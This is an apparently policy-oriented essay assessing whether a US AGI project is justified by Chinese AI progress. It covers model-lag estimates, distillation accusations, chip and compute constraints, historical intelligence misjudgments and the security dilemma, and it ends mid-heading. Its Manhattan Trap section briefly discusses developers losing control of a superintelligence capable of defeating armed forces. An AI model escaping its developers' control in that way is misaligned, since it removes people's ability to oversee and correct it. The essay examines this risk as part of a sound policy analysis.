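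Chinese labs may also be holding models back, as the commissioner Michael Kuiken assumes. But those that publish their weights usually release a strong model soon after it is ready. CAISI downloaded V4 and GLM-5.2 and ran them on its own servers, which it cannot do with a closed American model. If American labs keep their best models private for longer than Chinese labs do, the true American lead is longer than the measured one. This could change if more Chinese companies keep their best models closed, as Alibaba does.

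Part of what people call China's lag is the gap between open-weight models, where China leads, and closed models, where American companies lead. On December 3, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier, almost three months further back than China's K3.1 Pro.

### How much of the progress is copying

The White House accused Chinese companies of "industrial-scale" distillation in April 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA followed with a joint advisory accusing six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax. The advisory lists which American models each company targeted since late 2024 and how it disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six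 Chinese AI firms*. The agencies allege that the companies spread millions of requests across different accounts and platforms, according to CyberScoop.

The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*. But they call it the "critical core" of these companies' model development, as quoted in SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). A record of disguised requests cannot establish that distillation helped that much, because it doesn't show how good the Chinese models would have been without the American answers.

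Some evidence does suggest that distillation helped a lot. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told a House committee that Chinese companies have a strong motive to distill because they know they lack the capital, talent and chips to compete directly. Mowshowitz judged K3 "somewhat distilled" and thought it was closer to the frontier in post-training, which shapes how a model answers, than in pretraining, where it learns from huge amounts of text. One would expect this from a lab that copies answers, because copying doesn't replace the compute that pretraining takes. The Decoder suggested that distillation might also explain K3's weakness at hacking. American labs block many hacking requests, so a lab that trains on their models' answers may collect few good examples.

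Other evidence suggests that distillation explains only part of the progress. DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error. Chinese teams also copy ideas, as the Tencent scientist cited by Kyle Chan has acknowledged, and they can do that without access to an American model's outputs. In November, Reuters cited an unnamed American official as saying that Washington saw distillation as the main reason the gap had narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

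The evidence is consistent with distillation having contributed substantially to Chinese progress, but nobody has published a credible estimate of its share. If distillation since late 2024 had been the main cause, one might expect the lag to have shrunk sharply after that. Yet Epoch AI put the average lag since 2023 at seven months, and CAISI still found a lag of eight months in the spring of 2026. However, American progress also sped up over the same period, and distillation may have kept Chinese labs from falling further behind.

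According to CyberScoop, the agencies also infer from the scale of the campaigns that distillation is a critical part of China's industrial policy. The House report of November 2026 also treats the spread of Chinese open-weight models as a deliberate national strategy. Beijing may well approve of distillation, but the scale of the campaigns is weak evidence that it ordered them. Companies that are short of chips and fighting a price war would each have reason to distill on their own, because it is cheap.

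### What copying means for a US project

Suppose Chinese labs can match any American model six months after it goes on sale. If a US project doubled the pace of American progress and sold access to its models, Chinese labs would have better models to learn from and would speed up too. They would still be six months behind, but China would reach AGI sooner than it would have without the project.

The project could avoid some of this by keeping its models to itself, but it would give up the revenue and user feedback that help companies improve their models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on such feedback as an area where closed labs could pull ahead. Chinese companies could also keep distilling the private labs' models unless the government restricted those labs too. And hiding outputs would not necessarily protect ideas, as OpenAI found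 with o1.

Companies can also make distillation harder without a national project, by checking customers' identities and blocking suspicious accounts. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that abilities built on distillation may not last as detection improves. Qi says American companies are trying to stop their models' abilities from spreading, and expects this to force Chinese labs to rely more on their own compute, data and methods. That would probably slow them down at first, but it would also give them practice at the original work they would need to do to lead.

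### From today's lead to AGI

If the current lag held until AGI, China would reach it perhaps two to eight months after the United States. The current lag is a reasonable starting point for forecasts of the next year or two, since it has stayed within a fairly narrow range while the models changed enormously. But it is weak evidence that China could reach AGI first. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American, and reliably reproducing other labs' advances doesn't show that a lab can make the next one alone.

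Public scores could also become less informative as AGI gets closer. An American lab whose best model was speeding up its own research might keep that model private to protect its advantage and save chips for research. Chinese labs couldn't distill it, and they could appear to be catching up with the models on sale while falling further behind the ones American companies use internally.

All of the estimates from 2026 put the US lead at less than the one to two years that Aschenbrenner wanted. A US project would have to lengthen the lead considerably to meet his standard, and building AGI faster would not do that if Chinese labs could keep learning from the results.

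## Whether China has the chips, money and power to catch up

Chinese labs have stayed within months of the leading American labs despite having far less compute. Their progress in a crash effort would depend on how many chips China could make, buy, smuggle or rent, and on whether it had the money and electricity to use them.

### Two scenarios for the compute gap

In April 2025 the United States held about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China about 15 percent, according to figures in Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. These shares are based on where the chips are located, so China's excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

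In its December 2026 note, Rhodium Group instead compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute Chinese firms can use, under two possible American policies. In the transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, Washington shuts down smuggling and remote access and withdraws the licenses for selling Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The table shows how many times more compute the United States would have.

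| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict | 12 | 17 | 5 |

The 2030 estimates vary with how many chips China can make and how much American compute its companies can still reach. In the transactional scenario, Chinese firms have 20 percent as much compute as the United States without fast growth in Chinese chipmaking, and 33 percent with it. In the strict scenario, the figures are 6 and 20 percent. If the American total is about the same in every case, fast growth in chipmaking adds 13 or 14 percentage points to China's figure, and so does access to American chips. China could therefore make up for the loss of American chips by 2030 if its own industry did very well. It has little chance of doing so by 2027, because chip factories take years to build and equip.

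Rhodium Group thinks the likeliest outcome is a muddle between the two policies, partly because Washington fears Chinese retaliation.

### How many chips China can make

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful. Huawei's output is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, and Nvidia's is equivalent to 23 million. Huawei is therefore adding less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the top of the estimate's range.

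An AI chip needs logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, and usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data. China can probably make enough logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that the chip manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions a year for Huawei if it gave up all its other advanced work. Rhodium Group more cautiously expects enough dies in 2027 for between 1.2 million and 6 million Huawei chips, depending on how much of the available capacity goes to them and how many of the dies are usable.

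Memory is the tighter limit. Epoch AI estimates that only about 240,000 of Huawei's chips in 2026 will use Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM). About 510,000 more will use foreign HBM that was stockpiled by Huawei or smuggled in, and the remaining 750,000 will use slower memory. The stockpile will probably run out this year. China's memory makers are expanding quickly, but Nvidia is getting more computing power from each gigabyte. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers, and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, which together would give Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output of computing power.

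American officials estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, but Epoch AI now puts that year's output at 800,000. Even if the estimate for 2026 is also four times too low, Huawei will produce only about 15 percent as much compute as Nvidia. Huawei may also fall further behind Nvidia even as it makes more chips. In a deliberately generous projection from the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Huawei doubles its output from two million chips in 2026 to four million in 2027, but its compute still falls from 4 percent of Nvidia's to 2 percent.

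These figures make the fast growth in the Rhodium scenarios look difficult, though they don't rule it out. China has other chip designers besides Huawei, and much of Nvidia's output goes to countries other than the United States.

Growth in Chinese chip production also depends on foreign machines. Foreign suppliers still have about three quarters of the Chinese market for chipmaking equipment, according to Rhodium Group, although sales by the top five Chinese toolmakers have grown 36 percent a year. A bill before Congress, the MATCH Act, would press the Netherlands and Japan to stop servicing advanced tools already in Chinese factories. Without spare parts and maintenance, those tools would gradually fail. Washington therefore has some influence over Chinese production as well as chip sales, but China could retaliate by withholding metals and magnets that toolmakers need.

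AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* predicts that China will make significant numbers of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if American enforcement stays mediocre, and perhaps not until the late 2030s if it becomes strict. Those chips would come too late to help China reach AGI first if AGI arrives in 2027 or 2028.

### Chips from abroad

*Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (House Select Committee on China, April 2026) is the strongest official warning about China's access to foreign chips. It concludes that "China could not field a competitive AI industry" without foreign chipmaking tools, rented American chips, imported memory and abilities copied from American models. That is hard to prove, since Chinese engineers would have adapted in some way, but the committee does document that China depends heavily on foreign technology.

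China can buy some of the chips legally. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that Washington would refuse to license certain chip sales to China. Washington now decides case by case, and under the Federal Register text a maker can ship China at most half as much of a product as it ships to American users. The House Select Committee on China cited reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100, so these would add almost half as much compute as Huawei's 2026 output. But Beijing has limited such imports, so fewer may arrive.

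Smuggling is harder to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If an H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, that is enough power for roughly a million H100s, which is more than Huawei's output for 2026.

Trade statistics are part of the evidence that AI servers are reaching China by indirect routes. China reports 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending to China, because Taiwan records where a shipment goes and China records where the goods were made. A server that travels through Malaysia therefore appears only in China's figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, but those shipped through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, and Nanos and colleagues think only AI servers could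 explain that price. They count at least $11 billion of this trade in 2026. The prices are good evidence that these are AI servers, but they don't show which chips were inside or whether anyone had a license.

Chinese companies have also rented large numbers of chips abroad. ByteDance reportedly arranged to use about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Malaysia, in a project worth more than $2.5 billion, according to the House Select Committee on China.

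The November 2026 rule on such rentals applies only above a threshold, which Morrison Foerster gives as 12 million units of "total processing performance". That is about 760 H100s. An operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work among several small sites, because data centers that share workloads are counted together. Operators already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

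The rule quickly affected the market. Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and some data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. But Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. Enforcement has also been unreliable. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department reportedly waited months, until November 23, to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers.

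The House committee's proposals aim to slow China down without an American AGI program. They include licenses for chips and cloud access, tighter controls on tools, and heavier penalties.

### Money

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on data centers in 2026, or 2 percent of the country's GDP, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Rhodium Group found that American AI companies spent five times as much as Chinese ones on data centers in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025.

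The best-known sign that Beijing might respond is a plan to spend $295 billion (2 trillion yuan) on a national network of data centers. Bloomberg reported the figure in June 2026, as Lenta.ru's *Партнер России потратит почти 300 миллиардов долларов на развитие ИИ* (2026) notes. The plan was still a draft at that point and covered five years, according to Constantin's *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (2026). It averages about $59 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the American companies are spending in 2026. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

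At least 80 percent of the network's technology is supposed to be Chinese, and Chinese chips provide less computing power for the money. At the prices Epoch AI assumes, $20,000 for Huawei's best chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300, the B300 does about 3.4 times as many calculations per dollar. The two chips can move roughly the same amount of data per dollar, which often matters more than calculation speed when a model is writing answers. So China would get more for its money by running models for the public than by trying to train the best model in the world.

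A bigger budget alone would not solve the problem. At $20,000 each, all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026 would cost about $30 billion. China could buy that many every year under the plan and still have half the money left for buildings and power lines. James (2026), in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, also warned that Chinese chip production could limit the plan.

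### Electricity

China is much stronger in electricity. Rhodium Group projects that by 2030 China will have enough to power 280 gigawatts of data centers, more than double the American figure. Most of its coal plants run less than half the time, so it could supply many new data centers without building any power stations. Even so, it has been adding about 100 gigawatts of coal capacity a year. American developers face crowded grids, slow permits and local opposition.

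China loses much of this advantage because its chips are less energy-efficient. One of Huawei's large systems needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's GB200 to do the same amount of computing. At that ratio, 280 gigawatts in China would do the work of about 110 gigawatts with Nvidia hardware. Rhodium Group still considers that enough to match the total compute of the United States in 2030. But Rhodium assumes that the ratio will roughly hold, and Nvidia claims that its next generation of chips does 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the GB200. Unless Huawei improves nearly as fast, China's power surplus will give it less of an advantage each year.

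China's spare electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips. It would matter much more in the 2030s if China could by then make chips in very large numbers while American data centers were still waiting for grid connections.

### What pooling could achieve

The AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 Google had about 15 percent of the world's advanced AI compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 percent and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A government that put most of its country's chips into one project could therefore make up for a large national disadvantage in compute.

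Suppose the United States has 700 units of compute and China has 100, the sevenfold gap of the transactional scenario in 2027. Beijing takes 80 of its 100 units for a single training run. In the United States, five companies have 140 units each. Each puts 30 percent into its largest training run and uses the rest for customers, experiments and smaller models:

China's run: 100 × 0.8 = 80 units

Each American company's largest run: 140 × 0.3 = 42 units

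China's run is almost twice as large as any American one, even though China has only a seventh as much compute as the US. On these assumptions, pooling would put China ahead as long as the US had less than about 13 times as much compute. Strict enforcement would leave China barely ahead in 2027, when the US would have 12 times as much, and behind in 2030 if the gap reached 17 times.

However, the example overstates China's position because it assumes that all Chinese compute is equally easy to pool. If 30 of the 100 units were in rented data centers abroad, Beijing could not simply take them. The House Select Committee on China found that about a dozen Chinese chipmakers use incompatible software, so a training run that mixed their chips would be slower. If it lost a third of its speed, China would have the equivalent of 70 × 0.8 × ⅔, or about 37 units, slightly less than each American company.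 An American company could also respond by raising its share for training from 30 to 60 percent, which would give it 84 units without government help.

Winning a race in which AI improves itself also takes more than one enormous training run. Researchers need compute beforehand to test ideas about what to train, and afterwards to run many copies of the finished model. AI Futures Project modeled a case in which AI increases a lab's pool of top research talent a thousandfold, and found that progress speeds up only 25-fold because the lab runs short of compute for experiments. It therefore compares whole projects instead of single runs. In its scenario, China pools two thirds of its chips, or 10 percent of the world's compute, while the leading American company has 15 to 20 percent. The American company keeps a modest lead even though the United States has pooled hardly any of its compute.

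Pooling four fifths of China's chips in one project would also leave few to run the applications that Beijing wants throughout the economy, and the companies that gave up their chips would lose customers. Beijing could tolerate this more easily for a few months than for years, so pooling is better suited to producing one outstanding model than to staying ahead.

If China did pool its chips, the United States could do the same. With 80 percent of its compute in one project, it would have 560 units to China's 80, again seven times as much. This is the best argument for a US project based on the compute figures, but it only supports having a plan ready in case China pools its chips, and China has shown no clear sign of doing so.

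## Past US misjudgments of rival programs

Since the Second World War, American officials have both greatly overestimated and greatly underestimated foreign weapons and technology programs. Garrison Lovely compared the claim that China is racing toward AGI with one of the overestimates, the missile gap. Someone who fears a Chinese surprise could point out that the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb about four years before the date the CIA thought most likely. Officials have misjudged rivals' intentions as well as their capabilities.

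| Rival program | Error about intent | Error about capability | What corrected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Americans thought Germany was still pursuing a bomb after 1942 | They feared it was close; it never had a working reactor | Captured papers, November 1944 |
| Soviet atomic bomb | Little; they knew Stalin wanted one | They expected it in about 1953; the test came in 1949 | Fallout from the test |
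| Soviet bombers and missiles | They thought Moscow would build as many as it could | They overestimated output many times over | Spy planes from 1956, satellites in 1961 |
| Soviet biological weapons | Many thought Moscow had mostly given them up | They missed the program's huge scale | A defector, 1989 |
| Japan's Fifth Generation computers | They took a research project for a bid to dominate computing | They thought Japan might soon lead in AI | Visits to Japan for a few insiders; the project's end in 1992 for everyone else |

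### The German bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. German chemists had discovered nuclear fission the previous December, so the fear was reasonable. But in 1942 German officials concluded that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they left their physicists with a small reactor program. That program cost about $2 million, roughly a thousandth as much as the Manhattan Project.

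The Americans did not find this out for more than two years. In November 1944 the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists who followed the Allied armies across Europe, captured a German physicist's papers in Strasbourg, which showed that Germany was far from building a bomb. In April 1945 the team found the last German reactor, which had never sustained a chain reaction.

Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined the Los Alamos project because of the German threat, left at the end of 1944, but hardly anyone followed him and the work continued. By then the project had other uses. As early as May 1943 its leaders had discussed dropping the first bomb on a Japanese fleet in the Pacific, and some of them were also thinking about the Soviet Union. An AGI project begun because of China might also continue after the evidence about China had changed.

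### The Soviet bomb of 1949

After the war the Americans made the opposite mistake and underestimated a rival. According to War on the Rocks, Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, predicted that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build a bomb, and President Truman thought it never would. The CIA did better, but its forecasts got worse as it studied the question. In October 1946 it predicted a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, according to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005). In July 1948 it told Truman, in a memorandum called *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, that mid-1950 was the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 the most probable.

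On August 24, 1949, the CIA again forecast 1953 as the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested one five days later. American aircraft picked up the fallout in early September, but CIA analysts were so out of touch with the scientific side that they repeated the 1953 date three days before Truman announced the test, according to the National Security Archive.

The analysts had based their forecast of the first Soviet bomb on uranium supply. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's rich ore, while Soviet ore often contained only 1 or 2 percent uranium. Western governments also restricted exports of equipment for processing it, and a CIA report of March 1948 relied heavily on the assumption that these controls were working. To predict when the Soviets would have a bomb, the analysts estimated how far they had come and assumed they would continue at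 the pace of the Manhattan Project. The analysts gave too little weight to stolen secrets, German scientists and the great advantage of knowing that a bomb would work.

US analysts also had better evidence of the Soviet nuclear program, which they discounted. In January 1947, a source at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of purified calcium a month. The whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was to make uranium metal, perhaps 60 tons a month. The analysts saw that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but decided that the Soviets could not have enough ore to supply them. The Soviets were already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

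Estimates of China's computing power also depend on a bottleneck that the US government is trying to enforce, and the official US estimate of Huawei's 2025 chip output already looks much too low.

### The bomber gap and the missile gap

The shock of the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 may have made American analysts readier to assume the worst. At a Moscow air show in 1955, Soviet pilots reportedly flew the same few bombers past the crowd more than once, and Western observers counted them as a larger fleet. The next year, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have about 800 heavy bombers by 1960, but it ended up with fewer than 200. Photographs from U-2 spy planes, which began flying over the country in July 1956, helped lower the forecasts.

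After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, Americans feared a missile gap. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, in late 1957 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, and the CIA expected 100. By early 1960 the CIA had cut its forecast to 36 by the end of the year, but the Soviet Union had two.

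These forecasts were estimates of how many missiles the Soviet Union could build if it tried. The Pentagon did not begin to estimate how many it probably would build until January 1960. The Soviet Union built far fewer than it could have, because its first missile was bulky and slow to fuel, and Nikita Khrushchev chose to wait for a better one. He also encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that the number of missiles mattered less than what Americans believed.

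One *National Intelligence Estimate*, now published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, correctly described the Soviet missile program as proceeding in an "orderly fashion" and not on a "crash" basis. But an earlier estimate in the same collection had projected 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, which would have required something close to a crash program.

Corona satellites, which took their first useful pictures in August 1960, eventually gave the United States an exact count of Soviet launchers, according to National Reconnaissance, a journal on spy satellites. In September 1961, ten months after John F. Kennedy won the presidency while warning that the Soviets were pulling ahead, a new estimate put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The CIA concluded in its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) that its estimates had contributed to the crisis but had not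 caused it. The agency had an obvious interest in saying so, but Air Force officers and Democratic politicians had preferred the higher numbers.

### Soviet biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons program in 1969, partly because his advisers thought such weapons had little military use. In 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty banning biological weapons. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its program, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Much of the program operated inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and medicines.

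In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, in the Soviet Union, and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some leading American scientists found the story plausible. The US government suspected a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union had signed in 1972, and later said so in public. But the government did not learn how large the Soviet program was until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain.

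This is the most worrying precedent for anyone who takes the lack of evidence for a secret Chinese AGI program as a sign that none exists. A weapons factory can look like a vaccine factory from outside, and a data center used for a secret AGI program can look like any other data center. But a large AGI effort would be harder to hide than a germ laboratory because it would need so many chips.

### Japan's Fifth Generation and the American answer

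The closest parallel to the argument about China is Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government plan for advanced AI that Americans used to justify a program of their own. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started it in 1982 with the country's computer companies. Its planners wanted a new kind of computer that could reason, work out what a user wanted, and then do it. They meant to build it from many processors working in parallel, programmed in a language based on formal logic, as Watkins explains in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. Robert Cooper, the director of the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, thought Japan mainly wanted machine translation, according to Roland's *Strategic Computing* (2002).

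Many Americans saw a much bigger threat. Japan had overtaken the United States in memory chips within a decade. In a 1983 book, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to dominate AI as well. Feigenbaum, whose research DARPA had long funded, took the warning to Congress. That April, a leading staff member of the House Armed Services Committee complained to Cooper that DARPA seemed indifferent to "the Japanese threat". Cooper was asking for $50 million to start an AI program, and the staff member told him to spend substantially more.

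Cooper did not believe in the threat. He and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong technical path. But they wanted money for American computer research. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted, adding that he had used the argument "unabashedly" in private talks with members of Congress. President Reagan signed the funding for the Strategic Computing Initiative into law on December 8, 1983.

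DARPA's drafts show that the program was only loosely tied to Japan. Kahn's first proposal, in September 1982, justified the spending by Japanese competition. Eight months later he named the Soviet Union as the rival instead and promised "super intelligent computers" for defense. He had added military applications, but the core research was still in chips, computer design and AI. The executive summary of the final plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), doesn't mention Japan and bases the need for the program on holding off larger enemy forces. When officials can change the rival they name and keep the same core research, that rival is probably not their main reason for doing it.

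DARPA's program alone cost at least twice as much as Japan's Fifth Generation project, although Kahn had warned that Japan planned to spend five times as much as the United States on basic AI technology. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) reports that Japan spent 54.15 billion yen, or $416.54 million at 130 yen to the dollar. At the early 1980s rate of about 240 yen, the total is only $226 million. DARPA had spent about $1 billion by 1993.

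Neither Japan nor the United States succeeded in building a thinking machine. In June 1992 *The New York Times* reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project was ending with many of its goals unmet because the computer industry had moved in a different direction. The Japanese government offered the software free to anyone. But the project trained hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. In a favorable review, *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, Treleaven judged the plan itself the most valuable part because it had brought Japan's experts together and given its industry a shared view of the future.

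DARPA had promised a driverless vehicle that could cross 50 kilometers of open country at up to 60 kilometers an hour, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and a system for managing naval battles. *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* (Salisbury, 2020) explains that the basic difficulty was software that worked in one carefully defined setting but failed in others, a problem faster computers didn't fix. The program's original AI goals had disappeared by 1990, but it produced useful by-products. By 1989 one system could recognize a thousand spoken words with 94 percent accuracy, and the next year the military used a DARPA planning tool to move an army corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. DARPA's money also helped make highly parallel computers practical.

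How far Americans misread Japan's intent is open to dispute. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, maintain that the project was basic research for the world's benefit and was never meant to make Japanese industry more competitive. Japan probably did want to lead, however. Nakamura and Shibuya were writing after the project had failed commercially, when it was convenient to deny that it had commercial aims, and a trade ministry that recruits its country's computer companies is usually trying to help its own industry.

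The larger error, made by many Americans, was to assume that because Japan had beaten American companies at making known products better and more cheaply, it could do the same with AI, which nobody knew how to make. The evidence of Chinese capability in AI is much stronger than the evidence for Japan was. In 1982 Japan had only a plan, whereas outsiders have tested Chinese models and found them some months behind the best American ones. That is better evidence than China's success in solar panels and electric cars, which could tempt Americans to repeat the inference they made about Japan.

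### Why the estimates went wrong

Several causes recur, and each has a possible counterpart in the debate about China:

- Treating plans or potential as results. Air Force analysts counted missiles that the Soviets could have built, and Congress took fright at a ten-year plan in its first year. China's target of leading the world in AI by 2030 is evidence of what its leaders want, but not of what they will have in 2030.
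- Assuming that the rival thinks as one does. CIA analysts expected the Soviets to follow the American timetable, and many Americans expected them to share the American view that germs made poor weapons. An American who thinks AGI will decide the balance of power may too easily assume that Xi Jinping thinks so too. Analysts who expect AGI to come from huge clusters of chips could also overlook a Chinese route through robots.
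- Trusting one bottleneck. Confidence about uranium outweighed good evidence from Bitterfeld. Chips are a real constraint on China, but estimates of Chinese chip production should change when other evidence conflicts with them.
- Contempt. Truman asked how "those Asiatics" could have built a bomb. The belief that Chinese labs can only copy has more evidence behind it than Truman's view did, but it could fail just as suddenly.
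- Believing what the rival says. Khrushchev exaggerated his missiles and Soviet officials lied about Sverdlovsk. Statements by Chinese founders and diplomats call for the same caution.
- Relying on people who gain from alarm. The Air Force wanted missiles, Democrats wanted the presidency and DARPA wanted a research budget.

Proposals for a US AGI project could recreate that last problem. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) suggests that the project have its own division to track rivals' progress. The project would need that information, but a division that found China far behind would weaken the case for the project's own budget. Someone outside the project should therefore also estimate rivals' progress.

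### Whether these cases are a fair guide

These cases are famous because the mistakes were so large, so they can't show how often American estimates are wrong. As Steury notes, the CIA office that missed Stalin's bomb also consistently judged that Soviet threats were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, which was correct and arguably more important. In September 1964 Secretary of State Dean Rusk announced that China might soon test its first atomic bomb, and it did so within three weeks. But a month before his announcement, intelligence analysts had thought the test would probably come after the end of the year, partly because they did not know how much enriched uranium China had.

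The cases include both overestimates and underestimates, so they cannot show whether today's estimates of China are too high or too low. They are more useful as a list of things to check.

Unlike bombs and missiles, AI is also a field led by private companies. The historian Adam Tooze (2026), writing in Caixin, objects to comparisons with the Manhattan Project for this reason, noting that AI grew out of search engines and advertising. Chinese companies also publish many of their methods and models. Americans can download and test these models, which they could not do with Soviet missiles, so a mistake as large as the missile gap is much less likely for models that are already public.

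But the Fifth Generation project was fairly open too. Japan announced its plans publicly, and American experts could visit and judge the work. Cooper did so and reached the right answer, but told Congress something more useful to DARPA. Outsiders also still have to estimate important things that aren't public, such as how many chips Huawei makes, how many Nvidia chips smugglers deliver, and what the labs have not released. And because private companies are in the lead, analysts can mistake a founder's ambition for a government's, an error that hardly arose with Soviet missiles.

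## Whether a US project would bring on the race it assumes

If the US wrongly believes that China is racing to build AGI, acting on that belief could make it true. China has no known crash program, but an American program might give it a reason to start one.

### The security dilemma

A country that arms to protect itself can frighten a neighbor that had no plan to attack. The neighbor arms in turn, and the first country takes this as proof that it was right to worry. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and Robert Jervis analyzed it in a 1978 article. It arises because most weapons are useful for attack as well as defense, and neither government can be sure of the other's motives.

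Even if Congress funded the USCC's program purely as insurance, officials in Beijing would see the defense secretary giving AGI the Pentagon's highest priority rating. They would have read Aschenbrenner's prediction of an overwhelming military advantage. They could not be sure that Washington would never use it against them, so they might start a program of their own. That program would look to Washington like the race Helberg had warned of.

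But if Beijing would build AGI as fast as it could whatever Washington did, a US project would not cause a Chinese one, and holding back would only delay the US. The argument that a US project would provoke a race therefore depends on China's intentions as much as the argument for the project does.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from two assumptions that they think advocates of a race have to make. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that governments understand this, act rationally and put their own survival first. Without defending either assumption, they argue that anyone who accepts both should expect a race to be disastrous, because it would risk war, loss of control of the superintelligence and damage to democracy.

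If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, China would have to see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack the data centers or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps by hacking or with conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The United States would gain no lasting lead if Chinese spies could steal the project's results, but security good enough to stop them would give Beijing more reason to attack.

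Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might escape this danger and find a problem with each. China might not understand what superintelligence meant, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to race either. The United States might try to hide its progress, but the project would be too big to hide. China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that being careful would risk losing it.

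The US could still have a reason to build AGI quickly if the Chinese government does not yet see its importance. Beijing might come to see it later, as Aschenbrenner predicted, and an American might want to finish before then. In 2026, Beijing seems interested in AGI but in no hurry to build it. That makes a Chinese attack on American data centers less likely than Katzke and Futerman's assumptions imply, at least for now.

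The argument about control is stronger. A decisive advantage would probably require a very sudden jump in AI's ability, because rivals would have time to catch up or interfere if it improved gradually. A sudden jump also gives developers the least time to check that they can still control the system. If they lost control of a system that could defeat a great power's armed forces, they would be in mortal danger themselves.

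The argument about democracy is that whoever controlled AGI would have overwhelming power over other Americans as well as over China, making a coup much easier. Developers in a race would also work fast and in secret, with little public oversight. But as Katzke and Futerman recognize, a private lab that built AGI first would pose the same danger, so this is a better argument against haste and secrecy than against government involvement.

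### When holding back makes sense

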